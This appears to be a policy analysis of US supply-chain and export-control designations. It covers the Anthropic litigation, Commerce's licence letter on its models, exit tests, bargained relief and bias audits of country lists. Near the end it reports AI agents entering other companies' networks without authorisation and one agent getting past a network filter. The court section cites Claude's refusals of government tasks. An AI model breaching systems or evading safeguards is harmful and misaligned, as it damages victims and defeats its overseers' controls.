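Governments have treated domestic developers as abruptly as foreign ones. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted the terms to allow "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. On 27 February he announced on social media that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barring military contractors from doing any business with it. President Trump ordered every federal agency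 to stop using its technology. The Pentagon completed the formal designations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

The main evidence was a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had prepared the memorandum one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but the memorandum came from the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. After the company produced undisputed evidence that it couldn't access a model once deployed, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it, the government stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could interfere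 mid-operation.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She asked whether the Pentagon had given a genuine explanation that its own record supported. Judges applying this test defer to the agency on matters of expertise. She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the designation. Genuine urgency can justify acting without notice, as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money, but the government had not shown any. It could not claim secrecy either, because it had filed its entire record publicly. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements.

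The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The result depended partly on the wording of the two statutes. Section 3252, at issue in the California case, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713, at issue in the Washington case, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority focused on what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation.

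The majority found "ample support" for the designation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The court cited tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

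The courts disagreed about notice, and different wording doesn't explain why. The D.C. Circuit majority held that it was enough for the Pentagon to notify Anthropic promptly afterwards, give its reasons and let the company contest them. Five weeks before, in the Hesai case, other judges of the same court had refused to presume that an earlier reply would have made no difference. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic complains in its petition for a rehearing that the majority made that presumption.

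The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so it had ample time for a two-week exchange of letters. That weakens urgency as a possible distinction between the two cases, although Hegseth had formally found an "urgent national security interest". In April the D.C. Circuit had also refused to suspend the designation during what it called "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The exchange might not have changed Hegseth's mind, since the majority upheld the designation on other grounds, but it could have kept a mistaken claim about the technology out of the official reasons.

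*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and the government opposed it on 18 November. The section 4713 designation remains in force for now, while a permanent injunction blocks the broader measures that Anthropic challenged in California.

### A licence requirement by private letter

On 12 June 2026, while both cases were pending, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter imposing the licence requirement that led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which notifies one exporter directly that it needs a licence. Such letters usually concern exports to specific parties, according to Just Security, but this one covered every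 foreign national worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Because Commerce doesn't publish these letters, outsiders have had to work out the legal basis. In a letter to Commerce, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) identifies it as section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers military-intelligence users. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* instead cites a statutory power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. Lutnick may have relied on both.

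Press accounts of the reasons differ too. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick warned of misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, says he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick could have named a danger without explaining why these two models present it or why it requires a worldwide ban. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

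Lutnick partly reversed the decision after two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter also mentioned, without giving details, a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. A letter of 30 June lifted the controls on both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic's customers abroad had lost access for up to 18 days without notice, reasons or a procedure for objecting.

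### Why export decisions are harder to challenge

Companies could challenge the Pentagon's decisions partly because those decisions were subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, the general US statute on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's work from that statute.

Under the exemption, BIS does not have to give advance notice of a rule, invite comments or delay its effective date. BIS relied on this in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which prolonged the suspension of its 50 per cent ownership rule to 10 January 2027. BIS said it had not considered the comments already received on the ownership rule and would do so in later rulemaking. The exemption also removes the ordinary right to ask a court whether a decision was arbitrary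 or lacked evidence.

A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. After BIS put a subsidiary of the textile maker Esquel on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labour, Esquel argued that Congress had not authorised listings for human rights abuses. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to block the listing because Esquel had not shown the extreme and obvious error that such a claim requires. A mistake like the one about WuXi's ownership would probably not qualify either if BIS made it in an Entity List decision.

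Constitutional claims depend on who brings them. Judge Lin noted that foreign actors may have no right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. A Chinese company with American subsidiaries and property has a reasonable claim to it, but a reseller in Johor with neither probably doesn't. Foreign states have no such right, as the D.C. Circuit held in a 2002 case about Libya. Malaysia and Brazil can therefore comment on the November 2026 rule or complain through diplomats, but they can't ask an American court whether their diversion risk is "higher than normal".

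The exemption has advantages. BIS makes a large number of licensing decisions, and a lawsuit over each would slow it further. Judges know less than officials about chip smuggling, and a listing can be part of a negotiation that a court would disrupt. But the danger of stockpiling justifies only the lack of advance notice, not the denial of review once the restriction is in force and the company can no longer stockpile. Secrecy doesn't fully justify denying review either, because judges can read classified files, as the DJI case shows.

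### Reasons that protect secrets

BIS could give better reasons without waiting for Congress to change the law. It should aim to write notices that an honest company could disprove. The following minimum would apply to each named company.

| Part of the notice | What the company receives | What officials may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | The exact criterion, including which part of it applies | Nothing |
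| Alleged facts | What happened, roughly when and where, in enough detail to deny or explain it | Exact dates, names and methods of detection |
| Open evidence | Copies of public records, and the calculations based on them | Nothing |
| Secret evidence | A statement that it exists, and which allegations depend on it | Its content, if an independent reader agrees that a summary would expose a source |
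| Reply | A deadline, and a written answer to the company's main points | Names of officials |

For example, BIS might write: "Between April and June 2026 you reported 400 servers at a site in southern Malaysia. We have reason to believe that at least 150 were not there." An honest operator could answer with photographs, serial numbers or proof that it had moved the machines. A smuggler would learn that BIS knew about the missing servers, but not whether the information came from an inspector, a satellite or an employee. A phrase such as "significant risk of diversion" would protect the source equally well, but an honest operator would have no specific claim to rebut.

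Under this standard, WuXi would have received the ownership calculation, and Anthropic's engineers could have corrected the claim that the company could access deployed models. DJI would have learned what it had allegedly contributed to China's defence industry, unless an independent reader had agreed that even a summary was too dangerous to disclose.

That exception will sometimes be necessary, since even a vague summary can identify an informant if few people knew the facts. Britain handles such cases with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who read the secret evidence and argue for the affected person. After reading the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with that person, so they could spot an arithmetic error but might not know that the missing servers had gone back to the manufacturer for repair. When the exception is used against a company, someone like the UN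 Ombudsperson should at least read the whole file and recommend a result, and the government should have to give that person the evidence.

Longer restrictions should require more proof. The present test for the Entity List, "specific and articulable facts", is enough for a hold of a few weeks. For a listing that may last years, officials should also be able to show that any alleged conduct more likely than not took place. If they are predicting future conduct, as BIS did with Megaspeed, they should say so and state the facts behind the prediction.

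Countries need a slightly different procedure. BIS can send a government the diversion figures and its method for calculating them, and can usually allow two or three months for a reply, because a country's customs service changes slowly. Traders might stockpile in the meantime, but BIS could limit large shipments until it decides. Intelligence about a particular smuggler can stay secret, since a government needs only the totals and the types of failure to respond.

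## Getting off the list, and designations as bargaining tools

A company or country that deserved its listing but has since changed needs an exit test, which is a published condition that ends the designation once the listed party meets it. A fair hearing can only correct a listing that was wrong from the start.

### Why an exit test matters

Suppose, with invented figures, that a designation costs a country's data-centre industry $40 million a year, and that the inspections and prosecutions needed to stop diversion would cost $10 million a year. If these reforms raise the chance of removal from 10 to 60 per cent, they bring an expected gain of 0.5 × $40 million, or $20 million a year, and are worth the money. If no country ever gets off the list, they gain nothing. More generally, reform pays when

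(q − r) × D > C

where q is the chance of removal with reform, r is the chance without it, D is the yearly cost of the designation and C is the yearly cost of the reforms.

The incentive to reform also weakens if there is an easier way to get off the list. If the same country could get a 50 per cent chance of removal by buying American aircraft, reform would add only 10 percentage points, worth $4 million a year. Its government would then have little reason to spend $10 million on inspectors.

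A list meant to keep compute from a hostile army doesn't depend on this incentive, because nobody expects the army to disband. But a company that supplies the army may sell off its military business, and it then needs a way to show that the reason for listing it no longer applies.

### Four ways to end a designation

With fixed expiry, a designation ends on a set date unless officials renew it, so they have to review the evidence again. The European Union's main economic sanctions on Russia work this way, lapsing every six months unless all the member governments agree to continue them. This gives leverage to anyone who can block renewal. In January 2025, Hungary held out for assurances about its energy supply before agreeing to renew the sanctions.

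Under periodic review, a designation stays in force while officials reconsider it, so it doesn't lapse by accident. But the review can become a formality if nothing happens when officials miss one. A company on the Entity List can also ask to be removed. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare, but removal requires a unanimous vote, which is harder to get.

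An action plan, like those of the Financial Action Task Force, gives a government a list of tasks and deadlines. It is the most useful method for changing conduct if officials can measure the tasks and don't add new ones near the end. Under graduated relief, officials ease the restrictions as the country makes progress. The country's ministers then have something to show for unpopular reforms before the process ends, and officials risk less if they have misjudged the country. However, exporters have to track which stage each country has reached.

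A government can combine all four. The following timetable would suit a country listed for diversion, with illustrative figures.

| Month | Step | Effect on licences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Officials publish the criteria that the country fails, its current figures and a target for each | Case-by-case review |
| 3 | The two governments agree on tasks and access for inspectors | No change |
| 9 | Inspectors look for a random sample of 200 chips | If they account for at least 190, presumption of approval for orders of up to 1,000 chips |
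| 15 | Inspectors look for a second sample | If they again account for at least 190, presumption of approval for larger orders |
| 18 | Officials remove the country or publish the targets it missed | If they remove it, the country-wide requirement ends |
| 24 | Any remaining designation lapses unless officials renew it on fresh evidence | As at month 18 if it lapses |
| 30 | Inspectors check a removed country once more | If it fails, case-by-case review returns |

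Requiring two samples makes a country less likely to pass by luck. If 7 per cent of its chips are missing, it has about a one-in-six chance of passing a single check but only a 3 per cent chance of passing both. If 3 per cent are missing, it passes both about 92 per cent of the time. These figures assume that chips go missing independently, but smugglers often take whole servers, so inspectors may need larger samples.

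Eighteen months is a long time in the chip trade. A named company can change faster than a customs service, so the company's timetable could be about nine months.

BIS tends to put expiry dates on relief instead of on restrictions. Its approval of two Emirati AI companies expires in April 2027, and its suspension of the Affiliates Rule expires in January. Entity List entries and the five-country list have no end date. This is a sensible precaution when the relief is untested, but it means restrictions continue or return if officials do nothing.

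### Earned and bought relief

A party can earn relief by meeting the criterion that justified the restriction, or bargain for it by giving something unrelated in return. To tell which happened, a reviewer can ask whether officials would have given the same relief to a party that met the criterion and offered nothing else, and whether they would have refused a party that made the same offer but failed the criterion. Officials rarely answer such questions directly, but the timing of a decision and their stated reasons often help.

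A government can also ease a restriction because it now considers the goods less dangerous. BIS gave this kind of reason for its H200 decision.

### The H200 and the 25 per cent payment

When BIS moved exports of H200-class chips to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it cited the need to maintain US technological superiority and leadership in AI. It didn't claim that China had changed its conduct. The new policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States, and exporters must meet a long list of conditions.

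Some of the conditions concern the buyer. The chips can't go to military users. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A cloud provider can't pass model weights trained on the chips to customers not listed in the application unless BIS agrees. A Chinese company can meet these conditions by its own efforts.

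Chinese buyers have no control over the conditions that protect American supply. Exports to China must not delay orders from US customers or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them. For each chip model, the computing power an exporter sends to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The cap has some connection to security because it limits how much compute China gains relative to the United States. But the exporter counts all US shipments since the chip's launch, so the allowance grows as those shipments accumulate.

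An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment, and must do so in the United States. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the country on their way to China, which also allows the US government to collect a payment. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the government received 25 per cent. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*, an earlier arrangement for other chips reportedly set the share at 15 per cent.

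The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. Alongside the January rule, Trump instead signed a proclamation imposing a 25 per cent import duty on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to foreign customers. The law firm Baker McKenzie concludes that the rule and the proclamation together carry out his December announcement. BIS doesn't mention the payment in the rule.

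The payment is unrelated to the original reason for the restriction, because an H200 is just as useful to the Chinese army after Nvidia has paid duty on it. The duty might reduce sales by raising the price, but a lower cap would do that more reliably. BIS's argument about technological leadership could justify the relief without any payment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and Nvidia argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Both are reasons to sell older chips whatever the buyer's conduct.

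By May 2026 Commerce had reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials reportedly worried that the chips might have hidden vulnerabilities because they had to pass through the United States, the route that made the payment possible.

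Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200-generation chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. A 25% duty on that amount would be $600 million, though the actual duty depends on the value declared at import. In November the company said it had stopped shipping the chips but did not explain why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter mainland China.

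### The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended US restrictions to foreign companies at least half-owned by parties on the Entity List, on a separate list of military end-users, or under certain financial sanctions. A company with several such owners faced the strictest restrictions that applied to any of them, even if the most restricted owner held the smallest stake. Exporters also had to treat a significant minority stake held by such a party as a warning sign.

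Companies had a clear way to escape the rule, by reducing their listed owners' combined stake to below 50 per cent. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), Kessler said that loopholes had for too long enabled exports that undermined national security, and that BIS was closing them.

BIS reopened this one six weeks later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), a fact sheet on Trump's trade agreement with President Xi Jinping, lists the one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule among the American commitments. In return, China promised to suspend new export controls on rare earths, act against fentanyl ingredients and buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025. According to the law firm Jones Day (2025), the measures China suspended included its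 own rule extending restrictions to the affiliates of designated companies.

BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) mentions neither China nor the agreement. It estimates that the suspension would spare exporters 245 licence applications in a year. Many exporters would have stopped selling to the affected companies instead of applying, so the number seems small for what BIS had called a "significant loophole".

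The extension followed the same pattern. In late September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the trade truce would continue until 10 January 2027. For several weeks companies did not know whether this covered the Affiliates Rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). BIS confirmed the new date on 5 November, four days before the suspension was due to end. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the agency gave no substantive reason, but that the date matches the truce. China has since extended its own suspension of restrictions on exports of materials such as gallium and germanium to the United States until 27 January, according to UA.News' *China extends US export restriction suspension until January 27*.

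This meant that exporters needed a licence in October 2025 to supply a subsidiary 60 per cent owned by a company on the Entity List, did not need one in December, and may need one again in January 2027. The requirement could change without any change in the subsidiary's ownership or conduct. The United States clearly granted the relief in exchange for concessions from the Chinese government, not from the subsidiary.

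### What the Emirates offered

In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from Country Group D:4, which had brought it under the chip controls, to the favoured group A:5. This change would normally have ended the licence requirement for chips. BIS kept the requirement but exempted Emirati government agencies, eight American technology companies and two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42.

BIS set out its reasons in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Those directly related to diversion were the country's system for controlling trade in sensitive goods, its commitment to effective export controls, and the presence of a US export control officer who works with the authorities there. BIS also cited the country's cooperation against Iran, its role in the US military operation Epic Fury, and its investments in the United States, which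 BIS valued at over $1 trillion. A technology agreement from May 2025 also contributed to the change.

The defence partnership was relevant to part of the decision, since the rule also opened access to military equipment. It is harder to see how investment in American aviation or metals makes a chip in Abu Dhabi less likely to reach China. BIS gave no diversion rate or inspection results, and didn't say how much each reason counted. The Emirates may have earned its new status, but readers can't tell how much the decision depended on its investments. A Malaysian official who wanted the same treatment couldn't tell whether better export controls would be enough without similar investment.

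The treatment of individual companies is similarly mixed. G42 and Core42's automatic approval ends on 6 April 2027, and they will have to apply to keep it unless they have become American companies by then. Becoming American would bring them more firmly within reach of US law, but would not in itself improve their customer checks. BIS also promised, without giving a reason, to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

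Other companies in the Emirates can apply for approval, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. The deadline is useful, but the broader form of approval depends on US foreign policy interests as well as the applicant's compliance record. The Commerce Secretary must consult both the Secretary of State and the national security adviser before approving a company, but only one of them before adding a country to the five-country list.

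### Sudan and Cuba

The US list of state sponsors of terrorism shows that a written exit test doesn't prevent bargaining. The Secretary of State lists a government for repeatedly supporting international terrorism. To remove it, the President can certify to Congress that the government has provided no such support for six months and has promised to provide none in future, and the removal can take effect after 45 days. The law also allows a quicker removal after a fundamental change of leadership and policy.

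The United States added Sudan to the list in 1993, when Sudan was sheltering Osama bin Laden. By 2016 the State Department called it a cooperative partner against terrorism, and in 2019 the army overthrew its long-time ruler, Omar al-Bashir. Sudan was still on the list in October 2020, when Trump announced that he would remove it once it had paid $335 million to American victims of terrorism and their families. Four days later he notified Congress of the removal and announced that Sudan and Israel would normalise relations. Sudan's prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, had asked Washington to keep the two matters separate. The removal took effect in December.

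The payment was connected to the original listing, because much of it was for victims of al-Qaeda attacks that American courts had linked to Sudan's support. But it wasn't part of the exit test, which concerns recent conduct and future promises. Relations with Israel had even less to do with the test. Sudan probably met the written criterion well before it left the list, so these additional demands seem to have delayed its removal.

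Cuba's case shows how much a listing can depend on who is president. The United States listed Cuba in 1982, and President Obama removed it in May 2015 while restoring diplomatic relations. The Trump administration put it back in January 2021, citing Cuba's refusal to hand over Colombian guerrilla leaders and its sheltering of American fugitives. On 14 January 2025 President Biden certified that Cuba had met the six-month test, and Cuba announced the release of 553 prisoners the same day. Trump returned to office six days later and revoked the certification before it could take effect.

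Cuba's record over six months could hardly have changed much in six days. The two presidents disagreed about what counted as support for terrorism, about Cuba in general, or both. A government that can't predict whether meeting the test will help has less reason to try, and may prefer to wait for the next election.

### The case for bargaining, and its cost

Defenders of these deals can reply that leverage is one of the purposes of sanctions. A restriction that negotiators can never trade is of little use to them in a crisis, and what they get in exchange may matter more to security than the restriction did. American manufacturers need rare earths for missiles and fighter aircraft. If a one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule kept those materials flowing, it may have left the United States safer overall, and an elected president is entitled to make that trade.

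This is a good argument for allowing a president to suspend a restriction, but it doesn't show that the risk has fallen. When a government leaves a list because it met the criterion, a supplier can take its removal as evidence that chips are safer there. If half the countries that leave have bargained their way out, removal is much weaker evidence. Staying on the list also becomes ambiguous, because it may mean only that a country had nothing Washington wanted.

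Bargaining also rewards retaliation. China announced its rare-earth controls ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, and a month later it had secured the rule's suspension. Whether or not the rule provoked the controls, other governments could conclude that a threat to American supplies works faster than better inspections, though few of them could make such a threat.

Washington doesn't seem to treat every control as a bargaining tool. Malaysia and Thailand signed agreements on critical minerals with Trump in October 2025, and BIS still put both on the five-country list a year later. BIS also restricted remote access to chips while the truce with China was in force. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the new curbs could strain the truce.

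Separating findings from decisions would limit the damage here, as it would for new listings. For the Affiliates Rule, BIS could have written, "We still consider these affiliates a risk. The President has suspended the restriction until 10 January 2027 as part of a trade agreement." The White House had already published the information in the second sentence, so BIS had no need to keep it secret. For the Emirates, BIS could have graded the country's export controls first and then listed the political reasons for going further than the grade justified.

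The other side may object to a deal that leaves the finding in place. Sudan, for example, wanted to shed a label that deterred banks, and a temporary waiver might not have reassured those banks. Negotiators may therefore have to offer more in return for keeping the finding, or accept a smaller concession. If officials remove the finding anyway, they should at least record that the removal was part of a bargain, so that nobody later cites it as proof of reform.

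## Testing a list for double standards

Even when officials don't write down a bargain, it can show up in their decisions as different treatment of two parties with much the same record. The difference in treatment is a double standard if the two are alike in every respect relevant to the list's purpose. Outsiders can compare entries, though they seldom see the evidence behind any single one.

### Pairs, hidden names and near misses

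The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are both trading hubs with big data-centre ambitions, and both belong to Pax Silica. BIS starts from a presumption of approval for chip orders from the Emirates, but it reviews orders from Singapore case by case. One of its reasons for favouring the Emirates was the presence of a US export control officer. BIS also stations an officer in Singapore, so that reason can't explain the difference. A lower diversion rate in the Emirates could explain it, but BIS hasn't published figures showing one.

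An auditor who picks pairs of countries after seeing the list can always find an embarrassing one. The auditor should therefore match countries on the published criteria before looking at the outcomes, and then report every pair. If only one country in a pair is listed, that may be a mistake. But suppose this happens in six pairs, each with an ally and a non-ally, and the listed country is the non-ally every time. If alliance made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 64.

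Auditors can test the assessors directly by having one team grade a file that names the country and another grade the same file without the name. If allies score better when they are named, the name is affecting the grade. Specialists will recognise some countries anyway, such as a city-state that accounts for a fifth of Nvidia's billing. To limit this, auditors can give rates instead of totals, ask the assessors afterwards to guess the country, and set aside the files they guessed correctly. Some of the evidence is secret, so the auditors would need security clearance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is one candidate.

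Favouritism mostly benefits parties that officials leave off a list, so it helps to publish the scores of those that fell just below the threshold. If the threshold is 4.5 and five allies score 4.4 while no other country scores between 4.2 and 4.5, someone may have lowered the allies' scores to keep them off the list. The EU's tax list has an annex for countries that have promised reforms but have not finished the checks. Panama and Vietnam moved to it from the blacklist in October 2026, according to Eunews' *Panama and Vietnam removed from the EU’s blacklist of tax havens* (2026). For chips, naming the countries and developers just below the threshold could show smugglers where controls are weak. Officials could publish the scores immediately, labelled only "ally" or "other", and add the names a year later.

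### An audit of twenty countries

Suppose 20 countries cross the published threshold for listing, but officials use their discretion to spare some of them. The figures are invented.

| | Listed | Spared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Others | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Officials listed 25 per cent of the allies and 75 per cent of the others. Fisher's exact test asks how often a gap this large would arise if alliance had nothing to do with the decisions. It keeps the 11 listings fixed and hands out the label "ally" to eight of the 20 countries at random. There are 125,970 ways to do that. In 9 of them the list contains no ally, in 396 it contains one, and in 4,620 it contains two. That makes 5,025 ways to get a result at least as favourable to allies as the real one, and

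5,025 / 125,970 ≈ 0.04

This is the one-sided result. The two-sided result also counts the 3,135 outcomes that are at least as unlikely in the opposite direction, with seven or eight allies on the list. This brings the total to 8,160 and the probability to about 0.065.

Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant, so the choice of test decides whether the audit's result counts as significant. The one-sided test is fair only if the auditor said beforehand that they suspected favouritism towards allies. An auditor who would also have reported unusual harshness towards allies should use the two-sided test. Neither p-value is the probability that the officials were fair.

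With so few countries, a single decision can change the result substantially. If officials had listed a third ally, the one-sided figure would have risen to 0.11. A small audit can also easily miss real bias. If each ally really had a 25 per cent chance of being listed and each other country a 75 per cent chance, an audit of this size would produce a two-sided figure below 0.05 only about half the time. A result of 0.065 is therefore a good reason to examine the files on the six allies left off the list, but it neither proves favouritism nor clears the officials.

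The files might contain an innocent explanation. Suppose the six allies and three other countries that officials spared all let US inspectors visit data centres without notice, and the 11 countries they listed do not. Once the auditor takes inspections into account, alliance explains nothing more about which countries were listed.

Surprise inspections are clearly relevant to diversion, but the auditor still needs to check that officials recorded that reason before they decided. With 20 countries and a dozen characteristics to choose from, someone looking for an excuse afterwards will probably find one that fits. The auditor also needs to check whether the nine listed non-allies could have had an inspection agreement. If Washington offered one to every ally but to only three of the non-allies, the double standard may be in who was offered an agreement.

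The audit also takes the scores as given, so it cannot detect bias in the scoring. If assessors had marked allies leniently, some allies would not have reached the threshold, and the table would leave them out.

### Studies of bias in country lists

Most of the statistical evidence concerns the Financial Action Task Force, because it publishes grades for nearly every country. Basel Institute on Governance (2025) argues that grey-listing should not be a surprise, since it depends mainly on poor results against stated criteria. If so, any bias would come mostly from the grades.

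Littrell (2021), in *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments*, ranked 106 countries by their grades for anti-money-laundering laws and, separately, for practical results. The study then compared the 61 countries with white or black majorities, adjusting for the size of the economy, income per person, small-island status, and whether the country was the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. For practical results, it also adjusted for the grades on laws. Black-majority countries still ranked 22 places worse on results than otherwise similar white-majority countries, a gap that chance would rarely produce. On laws the gap was eight places, which could easily be chance.

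Assessors check laws against detailed standards but rely more on their own judgement when they grade results. The larger gap on results could therefore reflect bias, but it could also arise because some governments copied good laws without having the staff to enforce them. Vanuatu ranked 9th on laws and 102nd on results, while the United States ranked 77th and 4th. Littrell acknowledges that fitting so many variables to 61 countries invites a charge of torturing the data, and that the model may leave out something important. An obvious candidate is the number of trained investigators. Littrell also worked for the central bank of The Bahamas, a country that had left the grey list only months earlier, though anyone can rerun the analysis on the public grades.

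In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) compared countries' characteristics with their grades from two rounds of evaluations, the later of which covered 194 jurisdictions. Doubling a country's income per person was associated with a grade 0.16 to 0.27 points higher on a four-point scale. Countries with larger populations also tended to get better grades, and grades varied somewhat with legal tradition. The other characteristics they tested, including the type of political regime, had no significant effect, which is evidence against the idea that assessors simply reward democracies. But they didn't test for race or small-island status, and they studied the grades, not the decisions to list.

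They think wealth matters because compliance has high fixed costs. That difference would be relevant to a list about enforcement, because a government that can't afford inspectors is less able to stop smugglers. The list would also name mostly poor countries, without anyone intending it to.

Another test is whether a body lists its own members. None of the 19 entries on FATF's grey list in early 2021 was a FATF member, although FATF has listed members since. Timing can also be revealing. FATF eased its measures against Iran in 2016, during the rapprochement that followed the nuclear deal, and put the country fully back on its blacklist in 2020 after reforms stalled, according to RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*. The 2016 easing looks political, but Iran had also just committed itself to an action plan, which is FATF's usual ground for leniency, so the timing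 alone can't show whether politics drove the decision.

### Applying a criterion to American developers

The list-maker can also apply a criterion to itself and its own companies. Suppose US officials want to name a Chinese laboratory whose AI agents broke into other companies' computers, and write the criterion "its systems entered others' networks without authorisation". OpenAI would meet it, because its models reached Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026. Anthropic would too, because it disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

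Officials who still want to name only the Chinese laboratory need a relevant difference. They might point to disclosure, repair or state control.

Disclosure is relevant to a list meant to restrain unsafe development, because victims and regulators can act on what they learn. A developer deserves more credit for reporting a breach nobody else has noticed than for explaining a known one, since it could have kept quiet. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion when OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI's disclosure explained an attack that the victim knew about.

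Whether a developer has fixed a past failure is relevant because a designation is mostly about future risk. But a developer's promise is weak evidence of a fix. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer to strengthen its safeguards. It later reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. That is much less serious than entering another company's production systems, but it shows why an independent team should try to reproduce the original failure before officials accept that the developer has fixed it.

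State control matters for a list aimed at a hostile military, because an intrusion ordered by an intelligence service, unlike an accident in a test, reveals something about that government's intentions. But officials would need evidence of such an order, and a laboratory's address in Hangzhou isn't evidence. State control is irrelevant to a safety list, because the victim has the same damage to repair whoever owns the agents.

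A fairer criterion might cover a developer whose systems entered others' networks without authorisation if the developer ordered the intrusion, hid it for more than 72 hours after discovering it, or failed an independent retest six months later. This criterion might or might not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, but the result would be the same for a Chinese laboratory with the same record.

If the US government restricts a foreign laboratory for failing a retest, it should impose a comparable restriction on an American laboratory that fails, such as a limit on large training runs until it passes. Equal treatment doesn't require BIS to put OpenAI on the Entity List, which would do little to restrain a company that buys and uses its chips in the United States. But without some domestic measure, foreign governments can reasonably conclude that the US restricted the foreign laboratory because of its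 nationality.

### Europe's tax list and its own members

The EU's list of tax havens covers only countries and territories outside the Union, according to the Council of the EU's *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes* (2025), so it exempts the member states that write it. Eunews reports that eight entries remained in October 2026. Three were US territories (Guam, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands), two were British territories (Anguilla and the Turks and Caicos Islands), and the others were Russia, Palau and Vanuatu.

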